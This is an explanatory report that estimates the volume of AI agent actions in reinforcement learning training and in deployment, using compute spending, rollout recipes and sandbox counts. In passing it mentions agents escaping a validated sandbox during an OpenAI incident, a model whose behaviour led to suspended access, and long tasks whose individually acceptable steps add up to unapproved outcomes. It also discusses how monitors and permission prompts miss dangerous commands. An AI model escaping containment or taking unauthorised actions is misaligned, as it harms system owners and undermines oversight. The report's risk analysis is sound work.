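# Comparing the volume of AI agent actions in reinforcement learning training and in deployment

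## What is being compared, and in which units

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act as well as write. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside software services or messaging other agents. Agents acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

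During training, a model works through practice tasks, mostly on disposable machines and with no customer present. After release, the same model works for customers, on their files and accounts. It runs similar commands in both settings, and in either one a command can do something nobody authorised, such as deleting the wrong files or using another person's password. The number of actions in each setting partly determines whether training could cause as many of these unwanted effects on real systems as deployment does. The answer also depends on how an average action in training differs from an average action for a customer.

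No AI laboratory publishes either count in full, so an estimate has to combine measured figures, figures that companies report about themselves, arithmetic on those figures, and assumptions. In the examples below, any number that follows "suppose" is an assumption for illustration.

### The reinforcement learning loop

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a training system into three parts: a generator that runs the model, an environment in which the model acts, and a trainer that updates the model. The system draws a task from a stock of prompts, and the generator makes several attempts at it. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or cut-off, is called a rollout. The paper gives 8 or 16 as the usual number of rollouts per task, and 64 for some especially hard programming tasks.

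During a rollout, an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools. The model writes a command in a set format, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the model continues. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training system in which this repeats until the model gives an answer without another tool call, uses up its allowance of calls or text, or runs into an error. This all happens in a sandbox, a disposable computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything else. Rufus-Air's sandbox is a small virtual machine. The system runs the scoring tests in the same machine, then destroys it.

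The score is called the reward. For a programming task, it might be the share of tests that the code passes. In the most common open method, group-relative policy optimisation, the trainer compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The trainer then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the text and tool calls of the successes more likely and those of the failures less likely. This change is called an update. The generator receives the new weights and the loop starts again.

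If all eight rollouts pass, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the agents have run every command. In one of Chen and colleagues' own experiments, 55% of the problems were of this kind. If a developer publishes only the number of examples from which its model learned, that number leaves out the actions agents took on such problems.

### One coding task, in training and for a customer

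The company Cursor sells a coding agent, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a good example of a task. A programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The complaint is a couple of lines long and points to a source file and some logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the real cause is a fault in a build tool. Cursor uses this problem to test its models, but a training task can take the same form.

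In training, the system would load the code into a fresh sandbox for each rollout. An agent might search for the error message, open the file, read the logs, change some lines, run the tests, see them fail and try again. It receives a reward only when the attempt is over. No person approves these steps, and nobody could, because Cursor runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The safeguards between a command and the outside world are mostly software. Cursor routes internet traffic from its training machines through a service that enforces rules on each request.

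Some developers also monitor training automatically. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors read its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs before July 2026. The company now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation with tools once a model is at least as capable as its GPT‑5.6 Sol. A serious alert summons staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is supervision, but the person who answers an alert may see the action only after it has run.

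Now a customer brings the same bug. Cursor trains its model in the same harness that the product uses (the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits), so the agent may well make the same searches, edits and test runs. But the code and any passwords the agent can reach now belong to the customer. There is also a user overseeing the agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes this person as part of the production environment, and the hardest part to simulate.

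The person who asked for the work doesn't see every action a deployed agent takes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users clicked "approve" without paying close attention. Hightower (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company made an automatic classifier the default check for new sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts. Anthropic also studied its public programming interface, through which other companies build their own agents, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are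 upper bounds, because the classifier used to produce them sometimes detected a human where there was none. Deployment still differs from training because the person who asked for the work is often nearby and will notice some of what goes wrong.

### Four settings

Deployment here means only service to outside users. Agents also act outside training and deployment, when developers test their models (evaluation) and when developers' own staff use them for daily work (internal use).

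Evaluation, like training, uses set tasks, sandboxes and automatic scoring, but the model is not updated afterwards, and the safeguards sometimes differ. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity evaluations behind its July 2026 incident without the full protections of its released products, to learn what the models could do. Internal use is more like deployment because it involves real work and real accounts, though the model may be one that no customer has used yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built to work for very long periods, whose behaviour in limited internal use led the company to suspend access. Monitoring can also differ between these categories. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on its most advanced training runs, so it did not cover the evaluations behind the July incident.

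The ratio of training actions to deployment actions can change depending on how evaluation and internal use are counted. Suppose that in one year a developer's agents take 100 million actions in training, 20 million in evaluation, 60 million in internal use and 200 million in deployment. The ratio of training alone to deployment is 0.5. Counting evaluation and internal use as training raises it to 0.9 (180 to 200). Counting internal use as deployment and leaving out evaluation lowers it to a little under 0.4 (100 to 260). The effect on a comparison of unwanted actions could be even larger, because an evaluation that deliberately lifts safeguards may account for a far larger share of unwanted actions than of all actions. The safest approach is to compare training with deployment and report evaluation and internal use separately.

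It makes sense to classify an action by the setting in which it ran, however the developer later uses the record. Jackson and colleagues turn customers' sessions into rewards and can ship an updated model as often as every five hours, so a single file edit may serve a customer, which makes it deployment, and also train the next version. Some customer traffic is testing, which Anthropic cannot tell apart from production work, and it suspects that several of its highest-risk groups of actions were security tests. Customers' tests also count as deployment, though many of them probably affected nothing real.

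### Tokens, rollouts, actions and exposed actions

The most readily available unit is the token, a fragment of text (a short word or part of one) that a model reads or writes. Token counts track computing power and cost, so companies keep them and sometimes publish them. They are a poor measure of what an agent does to its surroundings, because a model that only reasons about mathematics may write a great many tokens and call no tools. In a talk about training summarised by the conference series AI Engineer, the speaker describes coding attempts with hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens but only hundreds of tool calls, or very roughly a thousand to ten thousand tokens per action. The ratio would be much higher for a developer whose training consists largely of mathematics, so using the coding ratio to estimate that developer's actions from its token count would greatly overstate them.

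Rollouts are the natural unit for people who run training, since batch and group sizes are counted in rollouts. But rollouts vary in length. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 during training, so the same number of rollouts meant about two and a half times as many actions at the end. Another of their runs averaged 12. The total also depends on whether discarded rollouts are counted. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, one run launched more rollouts than the trainer needed and discarded 60% of them. With a batch of 512 usable rollouts, that implies about 1,280 were launched, and the 768 discarded ones could take actions until the system stopped them. Deployment has no exact equivalent of a rollout, because a customer's conversation can stop, resume and change its purpose.

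Counting actions avoids most of these problems. A search or a file edit is the same kind of event in training and in a customer's project, especially when a developer uses the same harness for both. Anthropic chose the individual tool call as its unit because it could classify each call but could not reliably link separate requests from outside customers into sessions.

A shell command counts as one call whether it lists the contents of a folder or starts a script that changes a thousand files. Definitions also vary. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls a step an action even when it contains several tool calls, so its "actions" would need converting to tool calls. Some training calls never execute. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) stored the results of earlier calls and reused them when another rollout reached the same state by the same sequence of calls, which answered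 up to 70% of calls from storage. Since published averages usually describe calls issued, it is simpler to include calls answered from storage in the count and treat them as unable to affect anything.

Counting actions and judging each one separately can miss problems that only appear across a sequence. OpenAI found that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole leads to an outcome that no one would have approved. Judging each action in light of the earlier ones addresses this, but it is harder to do and makes any published rate of unwanted actions depend on how much context the judge had.

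Exposed actions, meaning those that can affect or extract something that lasts beyond the agent's own sandbox, are the most closely related to the harm in question. An edit to a shared code repository is exposed, unlike an edit to a file that is deleted with its virtual machine. If developers counted exposed actions, there would be little reason to count anything else. But counting them requires judging what each sandbox permits, and any mistake in that judgement would be hidden in the total. It is better to start from all actions and estimate the exposed share openly, as a separate step.

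The main unit is actions per year for one developer. A year covers both the bursts of training and the steadier flow of customers' work, and it can be matched to dated incidents. Counting each developer separately distinguishes a laboratory with heavy training and few customers from one with light training and many customers. The annual count also includes abandoned experiments and models that nobody intends to release, which can matter a good deal. For example, OpenAI began training research models in May and June 2026 that were not meant for the public, and one of them later drove the July incident.

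For a decision about a single model, a count over its lifetime is better, because training ends but deployed actions accumulate until the developer withdraws the model. Annual and lifetime counts can differ widely when use is growing. Suppose a developer uses 100 million actions this year to train a model that it will release next year. Customers take 200 million actions with the current model this year and will take a billion with the new one next year. The annual ratio of training to deployment is 0.5, but the ratio over the new model's lifetime is 0.1, or less if the model stays in service longer. The annual ratio is needed to work out where this year's side effects come from, and the lifetime ratio to work out what the new model will add over its training and deployment.

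### From actions to side effects

A side effect is a change to, or use of, a system or data that the owner of the task or of the system did not authorise. The expected number in a given setting is

H = N × x × q × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI office assistant prepares a million invoices and takes ten actions for each. Nine actions read and edit a copy of a spreadsheet in a sandbox, and the tenth emails the invoice to the customer. The number of actions, N, is then 10 million. The exposure share, x, is the share of actions that can reach beyond the sandbox. Only the email can, so x = 0.1. The unwanted-action rate, q, is the chance that an exposed action attempts something unauthorised, such as sending the invoice to the entire address book. If this happens once in a thousand emails, q = 0.001. The catch share, c, is the share of these attempts that a person or an automatic check stops before they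 take effect. If users notice the long list of recipients and cancel half the time, c = 0.5. The number of misdirected mailings is then 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.5) = 500.

The catch share, c, is easy to neglect but can matter as much as any other term. In an Anthropic study that Hightower reports, people approved 97% of permission prompts and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic classifier caught 89%. If those figures held in ordinary use, 86.4% of dangerous commands would get past the people and 11% past the classifier, so H would be nearly eight times as large with human review for the same agent doing the same work. These are a company's results for its own product, so they are better evidence of how much c can change the answer than of c's actual value. An alert that reaches an engineer after a command has run does not count towards c for that command, although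 it may prevent later ones.

Each share is a fraction of the actions counted by the previous one, so q has to be measured over exposed actions. A rate measured over all actions can be badly wrong. Suppose a million actions include 10,000 exposed ones, of which 100 are unwanted. Suppose also that another 1,000 unwanted attempts occur harmlessly inside sealed sandboxes. The correct q is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The rate over all actions is 0.11%, which would predict only 11 unwanted attempts among the 10,000 exposed actions. The value of x depends on what a sandbox actually permits, whatever its designers intended. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped in July 2026.

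With 1 for training and 2 for deployment, dividing one total by the other gives

H₁/H₂ = (N₁/N₂) × (x₁/x₂) × (q₁/q₂) × ((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₂))

The four ratios multiply, so a large excess in one can offset a shortfall in another. Suppose training involves ten times as many actions as deployment, but each is a hundredth as likely to be exposed. Suppose also that an exposed action is three times as likely to be unwanted in training, and that training catches nothing beforehand while deployment catches half. The result is 10 × 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, so training would cause 60% as many side effects as deployment. Break-even, where the two are equal, would require about 17 times as many actions in training as in deployment. The equation is also useful when N is poorly known, because it can be used to calculate the break-even difference in volume from assumptions about the other three ratios.

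H is an average, and the events behind it may come in clusters. The formula holds even if actions influence one another, but an expected 500 side effects could mean 500 unconnected slips by 500 agents, or a one-in-ten chance of a single episode with 5,000 unauthorised actions. H also doesn't measure severity. An unrequested comment on a public web page and the theft of a password that opens a hospital's records each add one to the total. Events could in principle be weighted by severity. Anthropic had its model score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, but it treats those scores as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements. Severity therefore needs a separate judgement for each side. Equal totals would not mean equal harm if one side's errors were mostly stray files and the other's included a break-in at another company.

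## Using computing power as a first bound on the two volumes

Laboratories rarely publish how many actions their agents take, but their spending on the chips that run those agents appears in investor documents, leaked accounts and stock-market filings. Computing power, or compute, is therefore the best-documented proxy for N, the number of actions. Company accounts usually divide compute between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users.

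### From compute to actions

An agent has to generate text to call a tool, so a given amount of compute can only produce so many actions. The conversion goes through tokens:

N = C × g ÷ a

C is the money spent on running agents, g is the number of tokens generated per dollar, and a is the number of tokens generated per action.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, provides one of the few public figures for calculating g. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated about 2 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning at a cost of around $1 million, or about 2 million tokens per dollar. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per action, the rough range for coding agents, a dollar would buy 200 to 2,000 actions, and a billion dollars would buy 200 billion to 2 trillion. These totals are probably too high for a frontier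 agent, because R1 mostly answered problems in text and its chips didn't sit idle while sandboxes ran commands.

The ratio between training and deployment is easier to estimate than either total, because some of the uncertainty about g and a cancels when the same model does similar work in both settings. With 1 for training and 2 for deployment,

N₁/N₂ = (R/I) × (r/d) × (g₁/g₂) × (a₂/a₁)

R is the compute used for R&D, and r is the share of it that generates agents' rollouts. I is the compute used for inference, and d is the share of it that runs agents for customers. Public figures exist for R/I, but r and d are mostly guesses. Because r can't exceed 1, R is an upper bound on the compute that generates rollouts, even when r is unknown.

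### What developers spend on research and on users

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and another $1 billion as that year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which means OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If it had assumed four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion.

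Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Other reports allow a check. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its inference expenses rose fourfold in 2025, which would take them from $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for the year. Subtracting inference from this total leaves $9.1 billion for R&D, close to the $9 billion projection that Epoch cited in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The roughly even split therefore seems to be about $1.25 of R&D for each dollar of inference.

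Leaked accounts suggest a slightly wider gap. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs reports a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, probably mostly inference, and R&D payments to Microsoft of $10.59 billion. If all of those payments bought compute, the ratio of R&D compute spending to cost of revenue would be 1.4. But the two sums add up to more than the $16.3 billion of cloud spending, so the categories can't match exactly.

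Epoch AI also estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. Both figures depend on press reports. Epoch takes the reported training figure to mean R&D compute. It calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, with the other 60% being the cost of serving customers. Epoch calls the estimates somewhat speculative.

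Anthropic has since moved further from an even split. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Adding the outlet's upper estimate for free users, who also count as deployment, brings the share to about 34%. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. On the same basis, the split in the first half of 2025 was close to even.

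| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D ÷ inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 | Investor documents, with an assumption about research costs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9.1 billion | about $7.2 billion | 1.3 | Arithmetic on press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 2.0 | Estimates from the company's filing |
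| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | Company's filing |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | Company's filing |

MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers. Other companies can run the models they publish, so the two developers' inference bills leave out some of the use of those models.

These figures are in dollars, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. Epoch can check OpenAI's total against the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which OpenAI disclosed was about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Using Nvidia's mix of chip sales, Epoch converts that capacity into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Outsiders therefore know the size of the fleet to within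 a factor of two, but they know much less about how OpenAI uses it.

Most R&D compute doesn't go into the training run that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the arithmetic operations in each released model's training, converted these into chip-hours and then into dollars, and compared the result with total R&D compute. By their estimate, final runs made up 9.6% of the total for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. An estimate of training actions based on a well-known model's final run could therefore miss most of them.

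### Why the two might be roughly equal

In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Epoch argues that the amounts of compute used for training and inference should be similar, for reasons that depend little on any one company's strategy. A developer can often improve a model's answers either by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute gives equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20.

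The exchange rate doesn't have to be one for one. Let an increase in training compute by a factor of 10^β save a factor of 10^α in inference compute. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, a shift of size t costs

10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

If the developer has already minimized total compute, a tiny shift in either direction saves nothing. Setting the slope at t = 0 to zero gives βT = αI, so T/I = α/β. If ten times as much training saves a hundred times as much inference, α/β is 2, and training should take two thirds of the total. For one side to be ten times the other, a tenfold increase on the larger side would have to cut the smaller by ten factors of ten. Epoch reads a 2023 survey of such techniques as showing that most trade about one factor of ten for another.

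Four of the six ratios in the table lie between 1.3 and 2.8. They don't test the argument directly, because it concerns the cost of training a model that people then use, while the table also counts every failed experiment. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for inference, a ratio of 0.28. That is still within a factor of ten of parity, but it is below 1, unlike those four ratios. The argument is therefore compatible with the figures, but it doesn't explain why total R&D spending should be close to inference spending.

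It also assumes that developers can predict demand and move chips freely between uses. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has had more demand than it could serve. Its low inference share in 2026 may partly reflect this shortage. Rough parity is a reasonable starting assumption for a large developer with many customers, but a poor one for a company like Z.ai.

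### How much of R&D is reinforcement learning

Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training (learning to predict text from a huge collection) as in all later training, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning therefore used at most about 1% of most models' training compute. That share grew with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Its successor, o3, used ten times as much compute for reasoning training four months later.

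In 2025, Epoch AI examined how long such growth could last. It put DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although both had learned partly from other reasoning models' answers. Epoch expected that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets in perhaps a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) still described spending on this training as generally small.

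At least one developer seems to have quickly raised its reinforcement learning compute to the level of pre-training. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4 had used about as much compute for one as for the other. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's site, reports that Cursor disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. The article claims that the same is true at frontier laboratories generally, but one of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, for which Epoch estimated that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes the laboratories as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning but does not give its share of training compute, and no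 frontier laboratory appears to have published that figure for 2026.

Even knowing reinforcement learning's share of a final run wouldn't determine r, since final runs use a small part of R&D compute. Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D compute and reinforcement learning takes half of each. Its share of R&D compute would then be 5% if none of the experiments used it, and 50% if they had the same mix as the final runs. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, as developers have strong reason to experiment with the method they are scaling up, but no public information rules out a value well below 50%.

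In October 2025 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this growth can't continue for long. He compared charts that OpenAI had published of o1's results on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer (inference) raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training compute would have to grow ten-thousandfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A similar chart for o3 fits the pattern.

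The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started so small. Going from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point and that gains requiring little extra compute would end soon after it.

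The charts cover a few models and mostly one kind of task, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart. The conclusion may also be wrong even if the slopes are right. Reinforcement learning may raise the highest level a model can reach no matter how long it thinks, and extra inference could not substitute for that. It can also teach skills that models learn poorly from text alone, such as operating a particular tool, and developers may devote a lot of compute to those skills even if performance improves slowly with training. Some of the poor scaling may also come from rollouts that grow longer during training. If length rises in proportion to the number of rollouts completed, a hundredfold increase in compute produces only ten times as many rollouts.

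The replies are fairly persuasive about what developers will do, which is what matters for counting actions. A developer that finds reinforcement learning inefficient but indispensable still runs all the rollouts. Ord's exchange rate can help estimate how many. It equates a 10,000-fold increase in training compute with a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which means β = 4 and α = 2, so Epoch's formula would give reinforcement learning half as much compute as inference. If R&D and inference use equal amounts of compute, that is also half of R&D compute. This estimate treats one model's lifetime as a year's budget, so it shows little more than that a share in the tens of per cent is economically plausible.

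### A worked ratio

Suppose that a developer uses equal amounts of compute for R&D and inference, that 30% of R&D compute generates agent rollouts, and that 40% of inference compute runs agents for customers. Suppose also that tokens per unit of compute and actions per token are the same in both settings. The ratio of training actions to deployment actions is then 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the table shows how the ratio changes when they are varied one at a time.

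| Assumption changed | New value | Ratio of actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 |
| R&D ÷ inference | 2 | 1.5 |
| R&D ÷ inference | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Share of R&D spent on agent rollouts | 5% | 0.125 |
| Share of R&D spent on agent rollouts | 50% | 1.25 |
| Share of inference spent on agents | 20% | 1.5 |
| Share of inference spent on agents | 80% | 0.375 |
| Tokens per action in training | twice those in deployment | 0.375 |
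| Tokens per action in training | half those in deployment | 1.5 |

Anthropic's filing implies a ratio of R&D to inference compute of about 2. A ratio of 0.67 allows for customers whose use doesn't appear in a developer's own accounts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products and customers, and Epoch AI thinks this could take up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet. If OpenAI splits 100 units of compute evenly between R&D and inference, and Microsoft adds 25 units of inference, the ratio is 50 to 75, or 0.67. The same adjustment would be a mistake for Anthropic, which pays for the compute when cloud companies serve its models.

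The ratio would be 0.02 if every input took its least favourable value for training, and 10 if every input took its most favourable. These figures therefore can't show which setting has more actions, and any claim to know from compute alone relies on an assumption about r or d. They do make it unlikely that training has vastly more actions than deployment. Even if a developer with twice as much R&D compute as inference compute spent all of its R&D compute on agent rollouts, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5, assuming agents took 40% of inference and tokens per action were equal. For training to have a hundred times as many actions as deployment, deployed agents would have to be a tiny part of inference, or actions in training would have to use far less compute. There is no similar limit on how far deployment could exceed training, because a developer might do hardly any agent training.

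### Where compute and actions come apart

Reinforcement learning uses compute to update the model as well as to run it. Epoch's parity article gives the usual rule that learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because the trainer also has to work backwards through the model. A token that is generated once and used once in training therefore takes 4 units of arithmetic, only 1 of which goes to producing actions. Chip time is split more evenly, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If generation runs at 10% of a chip's peak speed and updates run at 30%, each takes half the time. If the 30% of R&D in the worked example covered both, only 15% would go to generating rollouts, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.375. Discarded rollouts would push the ratio back up, because they produce actions but need no update.

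Model size matters as much, because the compute needed for each token is roughly proportional to it, at least for short texts. If a developer trains its largest model but serves most customers with one a quarter of the size, each unit of inference compute generates four times as many tokens, and 0.75 becomes about 0.19. The error would be in the opposite direction for a laboratory that runs many experiments on small models and serves a large one.

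The number of tokens in an action also doesn't determine how much computing power it uses, because software can store and reuse earlier calculations (known as cached input). Before each new action, an agent's model has to take account of everything it has read and written so far. Suppose the history is 50,000 tokens long and each action adds 1,000. Software that has kept its earlier calculations processes only the 1,000 new tokens, while software that has lost them processes all 51,000. In deployment, stored calculations may expire while a customer is away, whereas a training rollout usually runs without such breaks. But in training, every update to the model's weights makes the old calculations out of date. Either setting could use more computing power per action, depending on how the developer manages stored calculations.

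r and d have to be the shares of computing power spent on agents, because reasoning without tools uses tokens but produces no actions. If r covered all reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1's 2 trillion tokens would be counted as as many as 2 billion actions, at 1,000 tokens each. If d covered all inference, it would include customers who only ask a chatbot to explain a contract.

Unreleased experiments add to the count of training actions only if they involve agents. R&D compute is also used for pre-training trials that take no actions, and for agents that do a company's own work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Such work is internal use, so a developer's R&D compute may rise steeply without any increase in training. Direct counts of rollouts avoid this problem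 and several of the others, but developers publish them for only a few runs.

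## Counting episodes and actions in reinforcement learning runs

Developers who describe their training tend to publish either the number of updates in a run and the number of rollouts per update, or the size of their infrastructure, usually as the number of sandboxes they can run at once. Either can be used to estimate the number of rollouts. Multiplying that estimate by the average number of actions per rollout gives N₁, the number of actions in training.

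### From the recipe

N₁ = U × P × G × k

The number of actions in a run is U × P × G × k, where U is the number of updates, P is the number of prompts (tasks) per update, G is the number of rollouts per prompt, and k is the average number of actions per rollout. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, each using 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. The run then has 1,000 × 512 × 16 = 8.19 million rollouts. At an average of 50 actions per rollout, the agents take about 410 million actions.

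P is easy to misread because "batch size" can mean prompts or rollouts. A developer could describe the run above as having a batch size of 512 or of 8,192. Someone who mistook 8,192 for the number of prompts would multiply by 16 a second time and get 131 million rollouts.

G can vary between tasks. The Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model to use tools, and the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its system gave more attempts to tasks that the model often failed, by copying each one into several groups. If 100 of the 512 prompts had three groups each and the rest had one, an update would use 712 groups and 11,392 rollouts, 39% more than the simple formula gives.

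The formula also leaves out discarded rollouts. At the 60% discard rate in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, 8.19 million used rollouts would require launching 20.5 million. The discarded ones may have been shorter, so k should be an average over all launched rollouts.

### From the sandboxes

A developer that keeps its recipe private may still say how many sandboxes it runs. In that case,

rollouts = S × D ÷ L

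S is the average number of sandboxes in use, D is the running time, and L is the average time one rollout occupies its sandbox. Suppose 32,000 sandboxes stay busy all day and each rollout takes 30 minutes. Each sandbox then hosts 48 rollouts a day, for a total of about 1.5 million. At that rate, the 8.19 million rollouts in the earlier example would take a little over five days.

Real systems do reach 32,000 environments at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that DeepSeek uses for training and evaluation, where a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. Meituan's system also reached 32,000, on about 400 machines. However, these are peak figures, and S has to be an average.

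DeepSeek's figures show that estimating the daily number of sandboxes from peak use can give a result about ten times too high. One unit of its service, with about 160 machines, peaks at around 380,000 simultaneous sandboxes. Most are containers (a lightweight form of isolation) or small virtual machines, and the median container lasts 17.4 minutes. The unit serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. It would serve about 31 million if the peak lasted all day and the average sandbox lasted 17.4 minutes.

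Average use must therefore be well below the peak, but the median lifetime isn't enough to calculate it. The formula uses the mean lifetime, which is probably longer because 1% of the sandboxes last more than three hours. A mean of 17.4 minutes would imply about 36,000 sandboxes in use on average, and a mean of one hour would imply 125,000. The creation rate is even more uneven. It can exceed 5,000 sandboxes a second, while 3 million a day averages only 35 a second.

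Slow rollouts are one reason sandboxes sit idle. Suppose a job fills 32,000 sandboxes and waits for every rollout to end before starting more. If 1% of rollouts last over three hours, the job completes fewer than eight rounds a day, or fewer than 256,000 rollouts. If it replaced each rollout as soon as it ended, and the average rollout took 17.4 minutes, it would complete 2.6 million rollouts a day.

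Large developers have mostly moved to the second approach, asynchronous training, in which the trainer updates the model from finished rollouts while others continue. Meituan found this two to four times as fast as waiting for the others to finish. But the chips generating its rollouts handled only about 63% of the requests they had capacity for, partly because the system restricted new work for older versions of the model. If sandboxes were also used at 63% of capacity, the 1.5 million rollouts a day in the example would fall to just under a million.

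A count of existing sandboxes would also include paused ones, in which no agent is acting. When another job takes over the chips that DeepSeek is using for a training run, the system pauses the run's sandboxes and keeps their contents until the run resumes.

### One set of runs, counted both ways

Amazon's records allow a comparison of the two methods on the same training. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 runs between 3 and 17 October 2026 that trained a 35-billion-parameter model to repair software. Each task had eight rollouts and each update usually used four tasks, so the recipe gives 32 rollouts per update. The runs belonged to four campaigns, with 50 updates per run in the first three and 300 in the fourth. The "recipe" column below is calculated from those figures, assuming that every run finished. The other counts come from Amazon's records.

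| Campaign | Runs × updates | Rollouts by the recipe | Attempts started | Sandboxes for rollouts | Sandboxes for grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 × 50 | 51,200 | 81,102 | 79,861 | 113,407 |
| B | 16 × 50 | 25,600 | 42,409 | 40,136 | 59,164 |
| C | 35 × 50 | 56,000 | 453,155 | 396,810 | 568,930 |
| D | 39 × 300 | 374,400 | 1,036,028 | 720,332 | 1,147,595 |
| Total | | 507,200 | 1,612,694 | 1,237,139 | 1,889,096 |

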